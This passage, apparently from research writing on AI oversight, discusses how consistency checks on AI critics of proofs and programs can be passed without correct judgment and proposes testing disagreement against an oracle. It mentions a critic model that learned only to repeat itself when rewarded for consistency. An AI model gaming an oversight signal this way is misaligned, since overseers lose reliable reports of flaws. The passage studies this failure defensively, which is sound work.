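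The main weakness of consistency checks is that a critic can pass them without judging correctly. A critic that never reports a flaw is consistent, and so is one that always reports what a competent reviewer would believe, even when the reviewer would be wrong. Changing a proof's notation may also make it harder to follow, in which case contradictory verdicts on the two versions are better evidence of how well the critic reads the notation than of how well it judges the argument.

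Researchers could use the weak-rater experiment, where they have an oracle, to measure how well contradictory verdicts predict missed flaws. They might find that critics miss the flaw in 30% of the programs on which their verdicts agree and in 70% of those on which they disagree. Disagreement would then be a useful warning on the storage service too, provided the relationship held for harder work. The researchers should not reward the critic for consistency before making this comparison, because the critic could learn only to repeat itself, as Rahman and colleagues' model did.
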